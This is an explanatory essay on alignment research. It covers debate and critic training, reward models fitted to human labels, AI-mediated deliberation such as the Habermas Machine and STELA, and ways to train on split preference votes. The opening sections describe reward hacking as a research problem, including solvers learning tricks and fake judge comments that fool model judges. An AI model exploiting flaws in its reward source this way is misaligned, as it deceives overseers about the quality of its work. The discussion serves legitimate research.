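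It isn't clear whether the critic has to train alongside the solver. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that a fixed critic did help when it tested a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and the group selected the solutions that the judge scored highest. Without a critic, stricter selection made the chosen solutions less accurate on a set of programming problems. With a critic whose critiques weren't selected, accuracy no longer fell, and selecting the strongest critiques added no significant gain.

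The two results may differ because selection can pick only from answers the model already writes. Over many rounds of training, a solver can learn tricks it rarely produced at first, and a fixed critic cannot learn to expose them. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main experiments and acknowledges that training might reward tricks that work on every question.

Rules with stronger theoretical guarantees also need such tests. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models under the prover-estimator rules. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still observed a problem they describe as incentive misalignment.

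### From model judges to human labels

No experiment described here trained a model on verdicts that people gave after a debate. The judge built by Arnesen and colleagues comes closest, because it learned from human verdicts before it scored the debaters. A developer using human labels would train a similar judge, since training a model needs far more verdicts than people can give. Each of Wang's short runs used 9,600 answers in its first 150 steps. At five minutes per answer, a person would need 800 hours to judge them all after debates.

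The developer would therefore train against a reward model fitted to fewer human verdicts. The Google DeepMind team suspects that a model trained hard enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. This reward model is also a fixed source. It can repeat mistakes that people share and make new ones on answers unlike those they judged. More accurate labels would reduce the shared mistakes, but the developer might still need a critic during training to expose the new ones.

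The sizes of the effects probably won't carry over to human labelling. A solution that contains fake comments from the judge may fool a language model but look absurd to a person, while people have weaknesses that these judges lack. The maths judge could also solve many of the problems itself, whereas a labeller may have no way to check a medical claim. Every maths problem had one correct answer, and the Google DeepMind team expects persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise on subjective questions.

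For preference labels, a critic rewarded only for finding fault might also change what the model is trained to favour. In the ibuprofen example, the critic would help expose the false sentence, but even if both answers were accurate, it could still object that one omits a warning. A model trained on the resulting verdicts might learn to add every warning a critic could ask for, even if most users would prefer a shorter answer. The maths experiments can't show this problem because they scored only the final answer.

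People have a different job in the *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* post. They write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, while current AI systems are expected to judge the training of the next generation. The post presents this as research and doesn't claim that Google DeepMind trains its released models this way. In the other work described here, no laboratory states that it trains released models on labels from debates.

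To test whether debate improves labels, researchers could randomly assign labellers to judge answers with or without a debate, giving both groups the same total paid hours. They would fit a reward model to each set of labels and train a copy of the same language model against each reward model. Experts who didn't know which copy had written an answer would then check samples from several points in training. The later samples would matter most, because labels that seem better early in training may still contain a mistake that the model later learns to exploit.

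## What happens to value judgements, and what should be recorded when people still disagree?

If the false sentence were removed from answer B, labellers comparing the two ibuprofen answers would still have to weigh answer A's caution against the user's right to decide for herself, and no answer key can settle that. But discussion can change their labels, because value judgements also depend on what people believe, how they read the instructions and which cases they have in mind.

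### What a discussion can change

Labellers could switch answers after a discussion without changing any of their values. One may prefer answer A because she overestimates how often the two drugs cause harm together. Another may take "helpful" to mean "safe". A third may have pictured a user who lives next door to a pharmacy, and may change his mind when someone mentions a user who lives an hour away.

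The rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States changed partly because people pointed out cases the old rules neglected. According to the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the old system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics objected that it might discriminate against elderly people and that it ignored differences in medical urgency. The public consultation produced a formula that weighs ten variables, but it took 20 years.

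Two people who accept all ten variables can still disagree about how much each should count. The same can happen with the ibuprofen pair. Suppose labellers agree that A is 3 points better than B on caution and 2 points worse on respect for the user's choice. A labeller who gives caution a weight of w, and respect the remaining 1 − w, prefers A if

3w > 2(1 − w)

which means that w is above 0.4. Suppose someone then shows the group that the risk is smaller than they thought, and they all reduce A's advantage on caution to 1 point. Now only labellers with w above 0.67 prefer A. Those between 0.4 and 0.67 switch to B, although they care about caution exactly as much as before. The labellers who still disagree differ in their weights, and they may go on disagreeing however long they talk.

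### An AI mediator for political questions

Political scientists have studied such changes with deliberative polls, a method developed by James Fishkin. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in moderated groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants receive information as well as discussing the issues, so a change in their answers could come from either. The method is also hard to extend to large numbers of people.

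In a citizens' assembly, a representative group of citizens discusses an issue at length. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that these assemblies can make opinions either more alike or more polarised.

Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a faster method in which participants never speak to each other. They built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. Groups of about five people usually considered three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure was as follows:

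1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rank them.
3. Participants ranked the leading drafts and wrote private critiques of the winner.
4. The mediator revised the statement, and participants ranked the new versions.

Participants also rated their own position on every question before the first discussion and after the last one. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of the group on each side. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and one split three to two scores 20.

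Agreement rose by about eight points on average in the three main sets of groups. One person switching sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of discussions and had not changed in 60.3%.

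Just reading other people's opinions did not produce this effect. In a comparison experiment, 372 people rated each other's written opinions instead of group statements, and agreement did not change. But these participants never saw a statement that their group had endorsed, so the comparison can't show why people changed their views in the main experiments. A well-written compromise may have persuaded them, or they may have changed their views because they had learned what the group would accept.

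The researchers then recruited 200 people, representative of the UK population, for a virtual citizens' assembly. It met for an hour a week for three weeks, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions.

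If separate groups move in the same direction, they are probably not just following their own first speaker or initial majority. But the groups all used the same mediator, which could have pushed them the same way. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side a group's statements favoured and the direction in which its members moved (p = 0.15). The assembly also had no expert testimony, and the mediator didn't check facts, so groups could have converged on a mistake.

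Participants gave their final ratings immediately after the last discussion. The experiments therefore don't show whether anyone still held the new view a week later.

### Who moved?

Among groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the set of groups, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Members of the minority were probably more likely to switch sides than members of the majority. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, so the majority had more than twice as many people who could switch. If everyone had been equally likely to do so, minorities would have grown more often than majorities. However, some of the growth may have come from people who began neutral.

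The mediator's group statements reflected the minority's opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into numerical representations to estimate how much each side's opinions influenced the group statement. The minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first version, in line with its size, and 0.36 after the critiques. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move further towards the majority's position. People in the minority may have found it easier to accept a statement that included their concerns, but the experiments didn't test this.

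### Rules for chatbots from group discussions

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used discussion to find out how people want chatbots to behave. The researchers recruited 44 people in the United States for eight 90-minute video discussions, two each with female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Before each session, participants rated how appropriate they found six to nine chatbot conversations, using a seven-point scale. They then discussed each conversation with a moderator and rated it again anonymously.

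In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a computer science degree. The chatbot told him that he no longer counted as underprivileged because he had worked as a software engineer for five years. One participant would have preferred that it admit it couldn't judge his eligibility and direct him to someone who could.

The participants did not have to reach a consensus. Two researchers turned the participants' objections and suggestions into 38 rules, and kept a rule even if only one of them had identified it. This procedure preserves minority concerns better than a vote does, but it can produce conflicting rules. Bergman and colleagues note, for instance, that making a chatbot less harmful may make it less helpful.

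They compared their rules with the published rules for the language models Claude (Anthropic), Sparrow (Google DeepMind) and Llama 2 (Meta). The table shows the share of each set of rules that fell into four of their ten categories.

| Category | Discussion groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
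| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The researchers deliberately left out the most toxic conversations, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against them. The results therefore don't show that these communities care less than developers about harm. No group proposed rules without a discussion, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the discussion contributed. The paper's main results are about the rules and don't include how participants' ratings changed.

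Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on their rules, and they leave open whether rules developed with community input reduce harm more than developers' own rules. They mention a 2023 project in which Anthropic used public input to align a language model, but they group it with methods based on polling rather than live discussion.

### Does convergence mean a more considered view?

The case for convergence is that people understand a question better once they have heard how it affects others. Bergman and colleagues expect discussion to help participants understand their own preferences and to encourage learning and empathy. Experiments by Tessler and colleagues offer some support, since separate groups moved in the same direction on several questions. If labellers would stand by their new choices when asked alone, those choices are more likely to represent their values than a quick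 first click.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) argues for preserving dissent. It uses the term "perspectival homogenization" for the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement when an AI system is developed. Suppose one evaluator spots a privacy risk in a model's answer because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. If the others miss the risk and the developer takes a majority vote, her warning disappears from the record.

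Disagreement is also evidence about how confident to be. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, because it concerns the reliability of a judgement rather than its subject. If ten careful people split six to four on whether an answer is harmful, a developer should trust the majority's verdict less than if all ten had agreed. If discussion then brings all ten to agree, recording only the final label would hide that the case was difficult.

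Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that people who work in isolation can't learn from each other, and they describe the discussions in *STELA* as a promising approach. But they object to methods that remove disagreement by seeking consensus without letting people with different views engage with each other. The Habermas Machine seems open to this objection, because its participants never questioned each other directly.

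They also say that not every minority opinion deserves to be kept. Some dissent comes from a mistake, and some from knowledge that the majority lacks. Asking for reasons can help a developer tell the two apart. Their argument draws on earlier research in philosophy and the social sciences. It gives reason to expect that preserving dissent will improve results, but they didn't measure the effect on a trained model.

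The two positions conflict less if the developer keeps the votes from both before and after the discussion. The discussion can then correct mistakes without erasing the evidence that people disagreed. The positions still differ on which votes to train on.

### How a 60/40 split becomes an 80/20 split

Suppose 100 labellers compare the two accurate answers about ibuprofen, and 60 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the rewards under the Bradley-Terry formula is

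ln(60/40) = ln(1.5) = 0.41

The gap is 0.41 whether all 100 labellers are unsure and would each choose A 60% of the time, or 60 are certain that A is better and 40 are certain that B is. Asking everyone again would distinguish these cases, since unsure labellers would repeat their choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and certain ones would always repeat it.

The labellers then discuss the pair, and 80 of them choose A. The gap more than triples, to ln(80/20), or 1.39. The 20 extra votes may have come from people who heard a good argument for sending the user to a pharmacist, or from people who got tired of being in the minority.

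Conformity alone can produce this change. If 60% of a large pool of labellers prefer A and the pool is randomly divided into groups of 17, about 80% of the groups will start with a majority for A. If everyone then adopts their group's initial majority view, the overall split becomes about 80/20, even if nobody offers a reason. With groups of five, the split becomes about 68/32, a gap of 0.77.

The groups that start with a majority for B show which explanation is more likely. These groups will become more united behind B if people are conforming, but should move towards A if a convincing reason for A is spreading. A private vote a few weeks later would show whether the change lasted.

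Even a large dataset doesn't solve the problem if it contains only percentages. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the cautious answer about ibuprofen and 60% prefer the cautious answer about a diet. The two groups could be the same people, or as few as 20% of all labellers could be in both. The developer can find out only by recording who cast each vote.

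### Ways to train on a divided label

If the split remains after discussion, a developer can handle it in several ways.

| Option | What a 60/40 split becomes | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "A is better" | The more common preference | The size of the majority and all dissent |
| Soft label | "60% prefer A" | The size of the majority | Who disagreed, why, and how sure they were |
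| Several calibrated reward models | Models with 60% of the total weight prefer A and the rest prefer B | The split, and more than one consistent way of ranking answers | The labellers' actual groupings and reasons |
| Group-specific rewards | A separate score for each group | Average differences between groups | Disagreement within groups |
| Written rule | An instruction that covers similar cases | A reason that people can inspect and challenge | The votes, unless the developer keeps them too |

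A majority label treats a 51/49 split the same as a 99/1 split. A soft label preserves the difference by using the proportion of votes as the training target. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of a reward model trained on ordinary binary labels with three people's estimates of how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. The correlation was 0.80 on questions with a single correct answer, but only 0.57 on questions with several acceptable answers.

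They then changed the training so that the model would aim for a larger reward gap where people were likely to agree. The size of this margin was

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

where k is the number of votes for one answer out of n. A 60/40 split gives a margin of 0.2, an 80/20 split gives 0.6, and a unanimous vote gives 1. The correlation on questions with several acceptable answers rose to 0.63. This is weak evidence for the method, because the test covered just 150 pairs. The votes that determined the margins also came from a language model, which may misjudge how much people disagree.

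An accurate soft label doesn't guarantee that the trained model will reflect the split. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with a strength β, for moving the model away from its original behaviour. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the model starts out equally likely to give either. After ideal training, the odds that it gives answer A are

odds of A = exp(gap / β)

With β = 1, a gap of 0.41 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so the model gives answer A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 58 to 1, and the model gives answer A 98% of the time. Users then almost never see the answer the minority preferred, even though the reward model has recorded the minority's view accurately.

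Halpern and colleagues try to preserve the minority's view by training several reward models, each of which can train its own version of the chatbot. Every reward model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the models that prefer an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. The researchers measure the error as the average of

(model share − human share)²

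On a 60/40 pair, a single reward model that ranks A first has a model share of 1 and a squared error of 0.16. Two models with opposite preferences, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, have no error. Matching the split among labellers on thousands of pairs takes more models, but not one for every labeller. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen labellers, the expected squared error on each pair would be at most 0.01, for the same reason that a small opinion poll can approximate the views of a large population.

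Developers can't observe anyone's complete preferences, so Halpern and colleagues added reward models one at a time and trained each to reduce the error left by the others. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than the lowest possible for a single model that always picks a winner. The votes came from human labellers in three datasets and from other models' scores in the fourth.

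This comparison favors the new method because a single reward model trained on soft labels can also predict a 60/40 split, but the researchers did not count such predictions when they calculated the lowest possible error for one model. Using several models helps mainly later, when the developer has several versions of the chatbot to choose from. The system could show users more than one answer, let them choose a version, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights. Halpern and colleagues caution that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues.

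Using group-specific rewards requires deciding who belongs in each group. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very small groups may provide too little data for training. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that belonging to a demographic group does not by itself give someone the relevant knowledge. A separate model for each individual would avoid the grouping problem but could trap users in an echo chamber.

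### When a written rule replaces the vote

A written rule can lead to an answer that wasn't among the original options, whereas a vote can only favour one of them. After discussing the ibuprofen pair, labellers might agree that a chatbot should explain the interaction, give the general warning signs and recommend a pharmacist to anyone who takes a prescription drug. A developer could then ask the model for a new answer that follows this rule.

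People may accept a rule without agreeing on the values behind it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some participants endorsed a group statement because they thought the process had been fair, even though they didn't fully share the view it expressed. Developers should therefore not treat support for a rule as proof that everyone prefers the answers it leads to.

Drafting the rule also involves choosing whose objections count most. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine combined people's predicted ratings in different ways. Suppose five people rate two possible rules from 1 to 7, giving the first 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and the second 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first rule wins if everyone's rating counts equally, with an average of 5.8 against 4.8, but the second wins if only the lowest rating counts, with 4 against 1. The current version combines rankings instead, which gives people less to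 gain from exaggerating how strongly they feel.

If a language model drafts the rule, it may leave out the minority's concerns. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising opinions that 3,000 people had written on ten public questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views, according to a judge model trained on 3,600 human judgements. The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's own on 900 judgements not used in training, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Letting participants critique a draft may help, since the Habermas Machine gave minority opinions more weight after participants had commented on the first draft.

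Labellers can also interpret the same rule differently. One rule from *STELA* is that chatbots should give several perspectives on political issues but make clear when one side has a much stronger factual basis. Two labellers could accept this rule but disagree about whether the evidence on a particular issue is strong enough. Bergman and colleagues suggest that participants' reasons and examples could make such rules easier to apply.

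### Keeping the individual votes

A developer who stores every labeller's vote can calculate a majority label or a soft label at any time, but one who stores only those labels can't recover how each labeller voted. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* therefore recommends releasing the labels of individual labellers, as HelpSteer2's developers did in a later update.

When labellers discuss a pair, the developer should store each person's private choice before and after the discussion, the group they were in, and any reason they gave. A stated reason may not be what changed someone's mind, but the developer can check any factual claim in it. Suppose most of the 20 labellers who switched to answer A wrote that the user could speak to a pharmacist the same day. If this turns out to be false for many users, or if the labellers go back to B when asked alone a month later, the developer can still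 train on the original 60/40 split.
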